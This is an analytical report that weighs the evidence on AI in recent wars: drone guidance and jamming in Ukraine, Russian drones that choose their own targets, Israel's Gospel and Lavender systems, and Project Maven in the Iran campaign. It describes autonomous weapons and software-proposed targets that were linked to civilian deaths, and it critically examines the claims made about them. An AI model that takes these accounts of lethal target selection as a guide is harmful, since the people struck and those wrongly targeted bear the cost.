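Forecasters had only two sentences about Libya, which nobody could check, but for Ukraine they have hundreds of thousands of filmed strikes, many interviews with drone crews and a steady supply of wreckage. Russia began its full-scale invasion in February 2022, and by 2026 the two armies were launching thousands of drones a day at each other, Hunder reported in *Ukraine’s defense AI chief predicts ‘new paradigm’ of warfare* (Reuters, 2026). But most of the published numbers describe drones in general. Far fewer describe the AI on board, and readers can easily mistake one kind for the other.

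### Drones, and the AI on them

The war's typical weapon is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small aircraft, usually with four rotors, that a pilot flies into a target while watching its camera feed. The Ukrainian army expected to receive 3 million of them in 2025, nearly 2.5 times as many as the year before, according to *Battlefield math is changing in Ukraine* (Euromaidan Press, 2025).

Officials and analysts agree that drones now do most of the damage. Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's defence minister, said after the end of 2025 that they were destroying more than 80 per cent of enemy targets (Kyiv Post, *Ukraine Drone Troops Claim Big Russian Kill Scores*). CSIS's *Russian Blood and Treasure* (2026) reported that by mid-2026 some estimates attributed over 90 per cent of Russian casualties to drones. In September 2026 Fedorov put drones' share of battlefield strikes at over 95 per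 cent (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*).

These figures don't form a trend, because they count targets, casualties and strikes respectively. Fedorov also had more reason than before to quote a high figure, though the broad claim is well supported. Farrell (2026) reports in *Ex-defense minister Fedorov announces new 'Army of Robots' initiative* that President Zelensky dismissed him in July 2026, and that by September Fedorov had announced an investment fund, an "Army of Robots", and a defence company with the head of the American software firm Palantir as an early investor.

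None of this shows how much AI the drones carried, because a pilot can make every one of those strikes by hand, as most pilots still did in 2026.

### Why jamming made onboard guidance valuable

An FPV pilot needs two radio signals, one carrying video from the drone and one carrying commands to it. A jammer blocks them with radio noise. Russian troops often protect a valuable vehicle with a portable jammer that covers a radius of 200 to 300 metres, so the pilot loses contact with the drone in the last seconds of its flight. Hills and buildings can also block the signals when the drone descends behind them.

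Onboard guidance avoids both problems, because the pilot needs the radio link only long enough to mark the target. On longer flights, a drone that has lost satellite navigation can compare the roads and rivers below it with stored satellite images, a method the defence ministry described in Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (2026).

American Tomahawk missiles were already steering by pictures in the 1980s, and the Russian Kh-101 cruise missile does it with a unit weighing about 20 kilograms. Molfar Intelligence Institute's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (2026), a Ukrainian study of Russia's autonomous long-range weapons, points out that a cheap computer the size of a credit card can now do the same job. Armies can now afford to put this kind of guidance on weapons they expect to lose.

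Fibre-optic control competed with AI targeting as a way around jamming. The drone unrolls a thin cable that carries its video and commands, so radio jamming can't interrupt them. Russia fielded such drones in 2024 and used them to help retake most of the land Ukraine had seized in Russia's Kursk region. In Euromaidan Press's 2025 article *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia*, Vitaliy Goncharuk, a former chairman of Ukraine's AI committee, called fibre "far more effective" than AI targeting.

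Fibre-optic drones can't be jammed, so they also help show how much harm jamming does. Army Technology reported that they may miss as much as 80 per cent of the time. If that is right, they do little better than ordinary radio-controlled drones. Jamming would then explain only some of the radio-controlled drones' misses, and the rest would come from causes such as pilot error, faulty equipment and targets that moved or weren't there. The comparison is loose, since crews may save fibre for the best-defended targets, but it is a reason to doubt that overcoming jamming alone could multiply hit rates several times over.

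### Bondar's numbers

The most quoted figures on AI in this war come from *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 CSIS study by Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government. Bondar interviewed dozens of Ukrainian officials and Ukrainian and American manufacturers.

- In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI enhancements, out of nearly 2 million drones of all kinds.
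- Software on drones could recognise a target from about 1 kilometre away on average in combat, up from 300 metres earlier, and from 2 kilometres in the best conditions.
- Autonomous navigation raised the rate of successful attacks from around 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent.

The recognition distance is perhaps the most important of these findings, though the least dramatic. At 300 metres the software found its target at about the edge of a portable jammer's range, whereas at 1 kilometre it could lock on well before coming within that range.

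The 10,000 figure is a count of purchases under way, so it doesn't show how many AI drones had reached the front. Bondar told Breaking Defense (*Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine's drones*) that it covered only drones that definitely used AI guidance and that the real total might be much higher. Units and volunteers also fitted guidance kits themselves, which ministry contracts would not record.

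The hit rates are a shared professional estimate. Several of Bondar's interviewees, from different military organisations and companies, said the figures were correct, but some of them were selling the product. Nobody reported a trial in which similar crews attacked similar targets with and without the software.

The size of the improvement depends on the baseline. Frontline operators told Bondar that most FPV missions have a success rate of only 10 to 15 per cent, but that highly skilled pilots achieve 30 to 50 per cent. A rate of 70 to 80 per cent is about 1.4 to 2.7 times the skilled pilots' rate, less than the "three to four times" in the study's summary. So the software may help an army with many half-trained pilots more than one with a few excellent ones. Bondar found that soldiers could learn to use it in a day or less.

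A "hit" in these figures is also loosely defined. Operators expected the drone to strike within a "reasonable radius", meaning it would probably hit the tank or trench but not necessarily a weak point. Bondar described the same limit in VGI-9, one of the most widely used guidance systems. Skilled pilots flying by hand can aim for the thin armour at the back of a tank, so they might destroy as many tanks with a lower hit rate.

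It is also unclear which flights the percentages include. The software takes over only after the drone has reached the area and the pilot has found a target. Suppose, hypothetically, that a crew launches 100 drones, 40 get that far, and 30 of those hit. An accurate report could give the success rate as 75 per cent, counting only the drones the software guided, or 30 per cent, counting every launch.

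The study also did not break down its results by target or strength of jamming, and both could change the results substantially. Software that steers to a parked howitzer may fail against a truck moving along a rough track. Where jamming is light, the software adds little for a good pilot.

The hit rate of Russia's long-range drones can vary widely with the mission. The Institute for Science and International Security's *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* calculated that about 17 per cent of those launched in December 2025 hit something. During some very large or very deep attacks that year the rate fell to 5 per cent, while on days with 100 to 200 launches it reached 40 to 50 per cent. AI is not needed to explain this eight- to tenfold difference within the same family of drone. If Ukrainian crews used their first guided drones on promising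 targets in good weather, some of the apparent gain came from the targets and the weather.

Bondar also reported that guided drones needed one or two attempts per target rather than eight or nine. This may be the same estimate in another form rather than separate evidence, because a 12 per cent success rate means about eight drones per hit and a 75 per cent rate means between one and two.

A careful reader in 2025 should have concluded that onboard guidance helped, probably a lot where jamming was heavy and pilots were inexperienced, and that nobody outside Ukraine knew how much.

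### What soldiers said about it

Ukrainian units had already tried guidance once and lost interest. Viktor Sakharchuk, who runs the drone-software company Twist Robotics, told Euromaidan Press that the first large-scale use came in March 2024 and that enthusiasm had collapsed by June. He blamed a rival that sold cheap do-it-yourself kits without training. He has a commercial interest in blaming a competitor, but the same article describes soldiers who paid for upgrades and then stopped buying them, which fits his account.

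In 2025, Ukrainian soldiers described specific problems with AI targeting. Bohdan, a pilot in the 110th Mechanised Brigade, called it "raw, unfinished tech" that coped badly with vehicles on uneven ground. Heorhii Volkov, who commanded a drone unit in the Khartiia Brigade, said that the software worked poorly around trees, could mistake a shiny puddle for a vehicle, and was most useful when the target was already on fire.

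Other soldiers were grateful for AI guidance. In a Reuters interview late in 2025, a pilot with the call sign Mex described hitting what looked like a tank about 20 kilometres away. He said there was "absolutely no way" to have reached it without the guidance, according to The Gaze's *AI Targeting Systems Boost Accuracy of Ukrainian Frontline Drones*, which relayed the interview.

Soldiers are good witnesses to whether a product works, since they gain nothing from praising one that fails. But each knows only a few kits on one stretch of front, and the software changes quickly. Volkov described a forest and Mex described an open target, and both could be typical of where they fought.

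By the spring of 2026, AI target recognition was still weak. An officer in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces said that AI-assisted drones regularly missed targets that human pilots spotted, although the developers had plenty of footage of Russian tanks to train on. The officer spoke anonymously to Euromaidan Press for *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*. The officer's account counts for more than most official statements because it went against the interest of the officer's own service.

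In the same article, Merlin Hipp, founder of the German company Lancelot Systems, said its model could identify Russian vehicles with over 80 per cent certainty. He demonstrated this with percentages displayed above pictures of vehicles. Such scores normally express the software's confidence in a label. They don't show how often the label is right, and they are not hit rates.

In early 2025 the maker of one kit told Bondar that the kit could hit targets moving at 64 kilometres an hour, and Bondar's study put VGI-9's limit at 80. Yet Defense Daily's *Ukrainian AI-Enabled Drone Strikes Have Jumped 10-Fold This Year, MoD Says* described large trials that the defence ministry and Brave1, the government's defence-technology accelerator, were still holding in 2026. An FPV had to fly 2 kilometres, find a moving light armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it. The trials suggest that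 the ministry may not have fully trusted the manufacturers' figures.

### How far guidance had spread by December 2026

The defence ministry and Brave1 also announced that AI-guided strikes had risen tenfold during 2026. The rise is probably real, but it could have started from a small or a large share of all strikes. If AI had guided 1 per cent of the 819,737 successful strikes that Fedorov reported for 2025, ten times as many would be about 82,000. If the share had been 5 per cent, ten times as many would be about 410,000, or half of the 2025 total.

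A rough calculation suggests that only a small share of Ukraine's FPVs used AI guidance in 2025. Ukraine expected about 3 million FPVs that year and reported about 820,000 successful strikes by FPVs and bomber drones together, or 27 for every 100 FPVs. The figure for FPVs alone was lower, because the total includes strikes by reusable bombers. If half the FPVs had carried guidance that worked 75 per cent of the time, and the rest had hit 15 per cent of the time, Ukraine would have scored about 1.35 million hits. Crews did not launch every drone they received, and cameras did not record some hits, so the calculation proves little by itself. But it fits the judgment in the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) that neither army was using AI drones at scale in early June 2025.

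Trench Art, a site that covers the fighting, dates the first large-scale use of AI targeting to 2025 on FPVs and 2026 on fixed-wing "middle strike" drones. The best-documented example is the Hornet, a one-way attack drone from a partnership of American and Ukrainian companies. *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026) reports, citing a defence source, that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 of them in three months. In all of 2024, Ukraine had begun to buy that many AI drones of all types combined. The Hornet figure is round and comes from an anonymous source, so it calls for some caution, but even half as many would be a large increase.

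CSIS puts the Hornet's price at roughly $6,000 and its range at up to 150 kilometres, though Rozouvan's source gave a range of more than 200. The drone's software searches its video for targets, tries to distinguish decoys from real vehicles by their shape, surface and heat, and steers the final approach. These descriptions do not specify whether a person approves each target. American forces had noticed the Hornet too, and a photograph published with Rozouvan's article shows one being launched at a Marine Corps exercise in California in July 2026.

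Analysts have found it harder to show how AI affected the outcome of the fighting. CSIS estimated that Russia suffered nearly eight casualties for each Ukrainian one in the first half of 2026, up from two or three for most of the war, and gave much of the credit to Ukraine's drones, including those with AI. But Russia also lost much of its access to Starlink satellite internet early that year and kept sending small, poorly trained squads across open ground. AI was one of several things that changed at once, and the casualty figures for both sides are estimates.

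Hunder wrote that pilots still flew most drones in 2026. Early in a technology's adoption, its use can rise tenfold and remain a small share of the total.

### Russia's V2U and the drones over Kyiv

The early evidence of Russia's military use of AI is mostly advertising. In 2023 Russia claimed to have put AI on its Lancet loitering munition, but the evidence consisted of promotional videos and Russian media reports, according to Frontliner's *How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine*. Breaking Defense reported that Russia then apparently dropped the feature. More solid evidence came on 19 June 2025, when Ukrainians confirmed the first Shahed with a camera, an AI module and a radio link. Shaheds, long-range attack drones of Iranian design, had previously flown to fixed coordinates. Now a pilot could steer one, and software could take over if the pilot lost contact.

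The Russian V2U drone went further towards operating without human control. In autumn 2025 Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian specialist in military radio, examined a newly captured Russian drone that sent and received no signals, and said it could find and attack targets alone. The BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine* reports this but doesn't name the model. Frontliner reports that Ukraine intercepted a V2U near Pokrovsk that October. Mathrubhumi's *Nvidia-powered Russian AI drones can select targets without human control* cites a CSIS analysis which similarly found that V2Us lacked the parts an operator would need to control them and carried enough computing power to recognise targets. Coloured markings apparently helped them fly in groups by sight.

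A wrecked drone with no receiver is much better evidence than the Panel of Experts had about the Kargu-2 in Libya, because nobody could have steered it remotely. But analysts see only the drones that crashed or that Ukrainians brought down, and they can't tell from a chip how often the software chose correctly. Designs also vary, and Euromaidan Press described Russian AI drones in 2025 that flew in a marked group of six and carried mobile-phone modems, through which an operator might have reached them.

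On 2 December 2026 Russia attacked Kyiv in daylight with 29 jet-powered drones. They damaged four apartment buildings, the National Opera and the German embassy, and the city's mayor said they had killed nine people and injured 47. In The New Voice of Ukraine's *Jamming forces Russian drones to attack Kyiv chaotically* (2026), Beskrestnov, by then a presidential adviser, said the hits were scattered because Ukrainian jammers had cut off both satellite navigation and radio control, so the drones relied on their own guidance and struck essentially "anywhere". The next day a drone killed at least four people at a shopping centre, according to *Росія дедалі частіше б’є по Києву дронами із виявленням цілей* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a *Financial Times* report.

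Beskrestnov knows Russian electronics well, but he was also speaking for a government that wants more interceptor missiles, and he reminded readers that Ukraine depends on its partners for them. Scattered hits don't prove his explanation, because drones that had lost their way would also land in odd places. Molfar's finding that Russia fits a jam-resistant navigation module to its newest jet drones makes the explanation more likely. The analyst Ivan Luzghin goes further, arguing that Russia is using Kyiv as a test range and learning from residents' videos where the drones hit (summarised in Kryzhanivska, 2026, *Ukraine Drone Brief*). His argument is plausible but relies on inference about Russian motives.

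If Beskrestnov is right, these were fully autonomous weapons, because software picked the targets after launch, but they were poor ones. A drone that may attack any building in a city of millions needs little skill at recognition, so the attack is stronger evidence of what Russia will tolerate than of what its software can do. Ukraine has been more cautious. Bondar told GZERO Media (*In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*) that developers could already combine target recognition with autonomous flight on one drone, but that commanders refused to let it attack freely because it made too many mistakes. Those mistakes could kill Ukrainians at the front, whereas an attacker striking an enemy's capital does not risk hitting its own side.

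### Did fully autonomous weapons exist?

In the spring of 2026 Euromaidan Press concluded from more than a dozen interviews that weapons able to navigate and to find, choose and strike targets without a pilot did not yet exist. But one interviewee, a drone developer with the call sign Walrus, said both sides already had the capability and rarely used it. The V2U seems to be an example.

New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (June 2026) reported a test two years earlier of drones set to destroy anything in a given area. The source was a senior figure in the Ukrainian defence industry, who would be well placed to know but might also benefit from the publicity. As with the Kargu-2, the headline is firmer than one person's account can support.

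Much of the disagreement is about what counts as an autonomous weapon. Engineers tend to mean one that works reliably and in quantity, and by that standard they were right that nobody had one. A lawyer who asks only whether software selected the target would count the V2U, and possibly the 2024 test. For forecasting, it is more useful to know how many such weapons an army launches each month and how often they attack the wrong target, but nobody outside the two armies knew either figure in December 2026. That September, McAuliffe, a specialist in weapons technology, judged it plausible that a battlefield would have hundreds or thousands of fully autonomous drones within a few years (McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*).

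### Robots on the ground

Ground robots are a clear example of a weapon that spread without much AI. According to NDTV's *Ukraine Bets On Battlefield AI As The Race For Weapons Autonomy Intensifies*, President Zelensky said they had supported more than 20,000 missions over three months in 2026. Most carried supplies or evacuated the wounded, work that drones had made nearly suicidal for people in vehicles. Farrell writes that these machines are almost never autonomous. A person usually drives them over Starlink.

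Accounts of the first assault without infantry seem to conflict. In December 2024 Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no soldiers. Bondar noted that people controlled all the machines remotely. In 2026 Zelensky also spoke of a successful attack without soldiers, but that September Fedorov set the first successful assault without infantry as a goal for the following twelve months. He most likely meant taking a position as well as destroying it. Farrell points out that even after famous robot assaults, Ukrainians did not count the ground as taken until soldiers stood on it.

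### Delta and planning

AI may have helped Ukraine more at headquarters than on its drones. Delta is the Ukrainian military's shared information system. By Bondar's account, it gathers tens of terabytes of video, photographs, sound recordings and written reports a day. It shows enemy positions on a digital map that commanders and many soldiers can open on a phone or tablet. In late 2025 a deputy defence minister told the BBC that AI was analysing more than 50,000 video streams from the front every month.

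The software mostly sorts video. It puts streams that show fighting ahead of those that show empty fields, and it searches blurred or high-altitude footage for small objects that tired analysts would miss. When Bondar wrote, people still did most of the work of identifying and recording what the videos showed. A network of microphones called Zvook listens for drones and missiles and usually reports them to Delta within 12 seconds, with a false-alarm rate of 1.6 per cent. The founder of Griselda, a program that transcribes and searches intercepted Russian calls, estimated that it removed 99 per cent of the human labour, but this is a sales claim until someone checks how much the program misses. Kyrylo Budanov, then head of military intelligence, said in 2025 that AI was most useful for working through large amounts of data.

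Both armies also use AI in planning. Hunder reports that Ukraine used it to help plan operations, and that a senior Ukrainian air-defence commander worried that Russia's use of it to plan drone and missile attacks on cities could make each attack much quicker to prepare. Danylo Tsvok, the head of the defence ministry's AI centre, wanted a single system that would recommend decisions to everyone from frontline units to the high command. Outsiders have almost no way to check such claims, because planning software leaves no wreckage and video of a strike doesn't show how quickly it was planned. The ministry had also just set up the centre with British money and needed to show that it was worthwhile.

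### Predictions and what arrived

Ukrainian developers and officials make dated predictions unusually often, so their record can be compared with what reached the front.

| Forecast | Who made it, and when | Due | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least half the drones Ukraine bought in 2025 would have AI guidance | Bondar, estimating the army's aim, March 2025 | End of 2025 | Almost certainly missed; pilots still flew most drones in 2026 |
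| Fixed-wing drones would "soon" have final-approach guidance | The Fourth Law, a guidance company, in Bondar's study | 2025, presumably | In wide use in 2026 |
| Thousands of drones that find a target, bomb it and fly home | Yaroslav Azhnyuk, head of The Fourth Law, late 2025 | End of 2026 | Thousands of Hornets, but they don't fly home |
| People wholly or partly out of control and targeting decisions | Valerii Zaluzhnyi, former commander-in-chief, 2025 | 2027 | "Partly" is already true; "wholly" is rare |
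| More use of full autonomy | Walrus, spring 2026 | Autumn 2027 | Open |
| A humanoid robot kills a Russian soldier | Fedorov, September 2026 | March 2027 | Open |
| A "war of operating systems" | Tsvok, 2026 | 2029–31 | Open |

The developers were generally right about the direction of change but expected it too soon. They had reasons to predict early dates, since investors and ministries pay for things that are about to work. Azhnyuk was selling guidance modules when he predicted thousands of autonomous drones, and the deputy defence minister told the BBC at the same time that no such system yet existed. Zaluzhnyi's claim would be hard to prove wrong because he qualified it with "fully or partially".

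Outsiders added to the excitement, with Breaking Defense calculating that a million AI drones, each three or four times as likely to hit, would mean "easily a twelve-fold increase in killing power". But if half of a fleet becomes three to four times as accurate, it scores only 2 to 2.5 times as many hits. Even if the fleet also grew to 2.5 times its size, in line with planned FPV deliveries, total hits would be about five or six times as high.

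Sceptical forecasts also did poorly. In 2025 Goncharuk expected AI's effect on the battlefield to stay minimal for Ukraine, and Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* described full autonomy as out of reach and likely to remain so. Within about a year Ukraine was using thousands of guided Hornets a month, and Russia had probably let drones choose their own targets over Kyiv.

The soldiers' complaints that supported the sceptics were accurate for the FPV drones of 2025. Lyuba Shipovich, who runs Dignitas, a Ukrainian group that trains drone crews, gave a better clue to 2026. She told Euromaidan Press in 2025 that AI targeting already worked best 40 to 120 kilometres from the launch point, against fixed, valuable targets such as radars, where the risk of hitting one's own side was small. A year later, Ukraine was using the Hornet at roughly that distance.

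## Gaza, 2021–24, and Iran, 2026: software that proposes targets

Ukraine's Delta system mostly sorts video and marks enemy positions on a map. Israel and the United States have decision-support systems that go further and propose what to bomb. Israel used them on a large scale in Gaza from October 2023, and the United States did so in Iran from February 2026. Gaza may therefore have been an early signal of how a great power would fight, although the American military had been working on such software since 2017.

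### Israel's "first AI war"

A long bombing campaign uses up targets, and armies used to find new ones slowly. Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence service, keeps a "target bank" with the exact locations of tunnels, rocket launchers and people. Analysts had to confirm each entry with at least two independent sources before a senior officer and a military lawyer approved it, according to a *Washington Post* investigation republished by the NZ Herald. In 2019 the army created a targets division with hundreds of soldiers to speed up this work with AI.

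The division's first big test was the 11-day war with Hamas in Gaza in May 2021. The EurAsian Times quoted an Israeli intelligence officer who called AI "a key component and power multiplier", and The Jerusalem Post's *The AI game changer* reported that the army called the conflict the first AI war. Israel used a system called Habsora, Hebrew for "the Gospel", which combines many databases and suggests buildings and other sites for analysts to examine. Another program, Fire Factory, helped plan air strikes, according to IEMed (2025), the yearbook of a Mediterranean policy institute.

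The best-known figure from this war comes from Aviv Kochavi, then the army's chief of staff. *'A mass assassination factory'*, an investigation by the Israeli-Palestinian news site +972 Magazine, quotes him as saying that the "machine" generated 100 new targets a day, whereas at times in the past Israel had produced 50 a year in Gaza. That would be a more than 700-fold increase. But Israel struck at least 5,266 targets in Gaza in 2014, which would have taken a century to find at 50 a year. Kochavi must have been describing unusually quiet years or one narrow kind of target. A commander of Unit 8200 gave a more modest figure in a university talk, saying that data science had helped Israel hit 450 targets in 2021. Israel struck about 1,500 in all, so the software contributed to less than a third of them.

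### The Gospel and Lavender

After the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, Israel bombed Gaza much more heavily than before. On 2 November the army announced that the Gospel had helped it strike 12,000 targets. This was probably close to its total by then, since it reported 15,000 targets struck eight days later. The 12,000 must include targets the software didn't find, because the *Post*'s sources said the army began with its existing target bank and turned to the Gospel when the bank ran low.

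+972 Magazine based its November 2023 account on seven unnamed current and former members of Israeli intelligence. One compared the system to a factory and said that his superiors judged staff by how many targets they produced. In April 2024 the same outlet described Lavender, which rates people rather than buildings. According to Fortune's (2024) summary of the report, Lavender scored each person from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to a militant group, and at one point marked up to 37,000 people, with an accuracy of about 90 per cent. Longreads (2024) reprinted a passage in which one source described spending about "20 seconds" on each target, mainly to check that the target was a man.

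The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected much of this. It told the *Guardian* that April that Lavender was "simply a database" and that it had no AI system for predicting whether a person was a terrorist. In a longer statement, updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) says that an analyst must examine each suggestion independently, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target, and an operational commander decides whether to strike.

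The army's denial is most convincing where it rejects the claim that software selected targets by itself, since nearly all the journalists' sources described a person approving each strike, however hastily. The denial is less convincing about Lavender's scores, which three people described to the *Post*, including details such as extra points for sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant. It is also hard to reconcile with the army's earlier boasts about a machine that produced targets. The army wanted credit for its technology in 2021, but it had good reason to play it down once critics linked it to civilian deaths.

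The two sides were also partly talking about different things, since the IDF described its rules and the sources described what soldiers did under pressure. The *Post* reported that vetting a target took from three minutes to five hours, that the army cut the required human intelligence for a Lavender suggestion from two pieces to one at the start of the war, and that some poorly trained soldiers attacked with no corroboration at all. These sources were also mostly anonymous, partly because Israeli law forbids describing military technology without permission, so readers can't tell whether some of the same people spoke to both outlets. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out that nobody can fully check the claims without access to the systems.

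Lavender's reported accuracy is hard to accept at face value. If 90 per cent of the 37,000 people it listed were militants, the list contained 33,300 militants, but Israel estimated that Hamas had about 30,000 members in Gaza. Lavender also covered Islamic Jihad, a smaller group, so the figures could be right, but only if the software had found almost every member of both groups. It is more likely that the accuracy check used a looser definition of membership than the estimate did.

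Some Israeli officers thought Unit 8200's focus on AI had done harm that target counts would not show. Two former senior commanders told the *Post* that it was a significant reason why Hamas surprised Israel on 7 October. The unit had cut Arabic specialists in favour of engineers, and an experienced analyst who had found Hamas's plan for breaching the border could not get a meeting with the unit's top commanders in time. These officers had disliked the leadership they were criticising, but nobody disputes that the intelligence failure happened.

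### Project Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones recorded far more video than analysts could watch. That December, Maven's software began labelling people, cars and buildings in footage from a small drone in the Middle East. Government Executive's *The Pentagon's New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017) reported that the software labelled about 60 per cent of objects correctly in the first few days, and about 80 per cent after a little over a week and several updates. The general in charge explained that the new area had more scrub and fewer buildings than the training footage, along with animals the software had not seen.

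Maven soon influenced strikes too. In *Project Maven*, a 2026 book, the journalist Katrina Manson revealed that the software was used during the 2019 raid in Syria that killed Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), which draws on the book, reports that Maven detected a vehicle near the compound that American observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The attack killed two men. The survivor, who lost an arm, said he and his two friends were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim.

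Google left the project in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir replaced it. Palantir built the Maven Smart System, which shows drone, satellite, radar and other data on one map, marks possible targets and suggests which unit could strike them. The Army's 18th Airborne Corps tested it in a series of exercises in 2023 and 2024. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* quotes an assessment which found that about 20 people using it matched the performance of the targeting cell of more than 2,000 people used in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. An exercise is much easier than a war, but even if a war required 200 people, that would still be a large reduction in staff.

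In February 2024, the US military officially confirmed that Maven was helping to find targets for American bombs. Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, said it had helped identify targets for more than 85 strikes in Iraq and Syria on 2 February. In Bloomberg's *US Used AI to Help Find Middle East Targets for Airstrikes*, she added that people checked every step and that software that recommended the order of attack or the best weapon had "frequently" done worse than humans.

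Two years later, Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) examined the death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a student killed in one of those strikes. A military spokesperson first said there was no indication that AI had played a part, and then that the command had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes Moore had described. Outsiders had been unable to tell whether software chose a target in Libya, but here the military that dropped the bomb said it could not tell either.

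### The air campaign against Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, died in the opening strikes. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), the White House counted more than 13,000 targets hit in the first 38 days, including over 2,000 command posts and related sites, 1,500 air-defence targets and 1,450 industrial targets. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that AI tools let his staff sift vast amounts of data "in seconds".

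AI's contribution to the pace is less clear. CSIS calls 1,000 targets in a day a tenfold increase over what was possible before the Maven Smart System. But Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) quotes Cooper describing the effort as nearly "double the scale" of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003. If he meant the number of targets, the United States could hit about 500 a day before it had any such software. The tenfold figure probably describes how fast analysts can find targets, which is only one part of an air campaign. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war.

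The first day's targets included a girls' primary school in Minab. Between 156 and more than 170 people were reported killed, most of them children. The building had once belonged to a military base. According to Central Command's preliminary assessment, its maps did not show that the building had become a school. Officials told the *New York Times* that human error was a more likely cause than new technology. But if the software ranked targets using the same outdated maps, the two causes are hard to separate. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told *Newsweek* that AI which simply copies existing military tasks can speed up such errors.

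By July, Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets in Iran was "mostly exhausted". In August, Steckler concluded that AI had significantly increased the speed and scale of the strikes without bringing strategic success or fundamentally changing how America fights. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that in late November Iran was still striking American forces in the region and the Strait of Hormuz was effectively blockaded.

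### What a count of targets leaves out

Comparing the Gaza wars with the Iran campaign shows how little the number of targets reveals about the software.

| Campaign | Targets struck | Days | Targets per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel in Gaza, 2008–09 | 3,400 | 22 | 155 |
| Israel in Gaza, 2012 | About 1,500 | 8 | 188 |
| Israel in Gaza, 2014 | 5,266–6,231 | 51 | 103–122 |
| Israel in Gaza, May 2021 | 1,500 | 11 | 136 |
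| Israel in Gaza, October–November 2023 | 15,000 | 35 | 429 |
| United States in Iran, 2026 | More than 13,000 | 38 | 342 |

(The Gaza figures come from +972 Magazine and the Iran figures from Klare.)

In its "first AI war" in 2021, Israel hit fewer targets per day than in its 2008 and 2012 campaigns, which it fought without the Gospel. The daily rate then tripled between 2021 and 2023, although the army had the Gospel in both years. Better software may explain part of the increase, but the army had also loosened its criteria for targets, which can lengthen a target list by itself. Almost half the targets in the first five days of the 2023 war, 1,329 of 2,687, were "power targets" such as high-rises and public buildings, which +972's sources said the army hit mainly to put pressure on civilians. The same sources said officers now approved strikes on the homes of junior Hamas members, which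 they had not regularly done before.

The count also does not measure accuracy. The thousand targets of the first day included the school in Minab, which the total counts in the same way as a missile launcher. To judge accuracy, an analyst would need to know how many of the software's proposed targets were correctly identified, how many mistakes reviewers caught, and what investigators found after the strikes. Neither military has published these figures. The published evidence varies widely: Maven's accuracy improved from 60 to 80 per cent within days in 2017, but Airwars reports that it can fall below 30 per cent in deserts where weather quickly changes the landscape.

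Generating more targets may add little military value. Planners normally strike the most important targets first, so the ten-thousandth on a list is likely to matter much less than the tenth. Intelligence officers told +972 that, at 100 to 200 targets a day, Israel had run out of militarily valuable ones within three weeks in 2014 and 10 days in 2021. With the Gospel, the list no longer ran out in 2023. Yet two weeks into the bombing, the Israeli commentator Avi Issacharoff wrote that Hamas's military wing did not seem to have suffered significant harm.

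Faster software also helps only when finding targets is what limits a campaign. The head of the agency that then ran much of Maven said in 2025 that it could make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. At that rate it would make 24,000 decisions a day, about 70 times the number of targets the United States struck in Iran on an average day. The limit in Iran must have been something else, such as aircraft, munitions or the number of targets worth striking. Steven Feldstein, a former American official who studies AI in war, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

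### Which army came first

| Year | Israel | United States |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | – | Maven labels objects in drone video over the Middle East |
| 2019 | Army creates its targets division | Maven detects a vehicle in Syria that American forces then attack |
| 2020 | Unit 8200 develops Lavender | – |
| 2021 | First operational use of the Gospel | – |
| 2023 | Gospel helps to supply targets for the bombing of Gaza | Exercises with Maven, then operations after 7 October |
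| 2024 | Journalists reveal Lavender | Central Command confirms that Maven found targets for strikes |
| 2026 | Uses its own data systems in the war on Iran | Uses the Maven Smart System in the war on Iran |

On this record, Israel's claim to the first AI war is doubtful, because American forces had carried out an attack with Maven's help two years earlier. The fighting in Gaza could not have been an early signal of a technology the United States already had. But the public did not learn about Maven's role in the 2019 attack until 2026, so a forecaster without access to classified information would reasonably have thought in 2021 that Israel was ahead.

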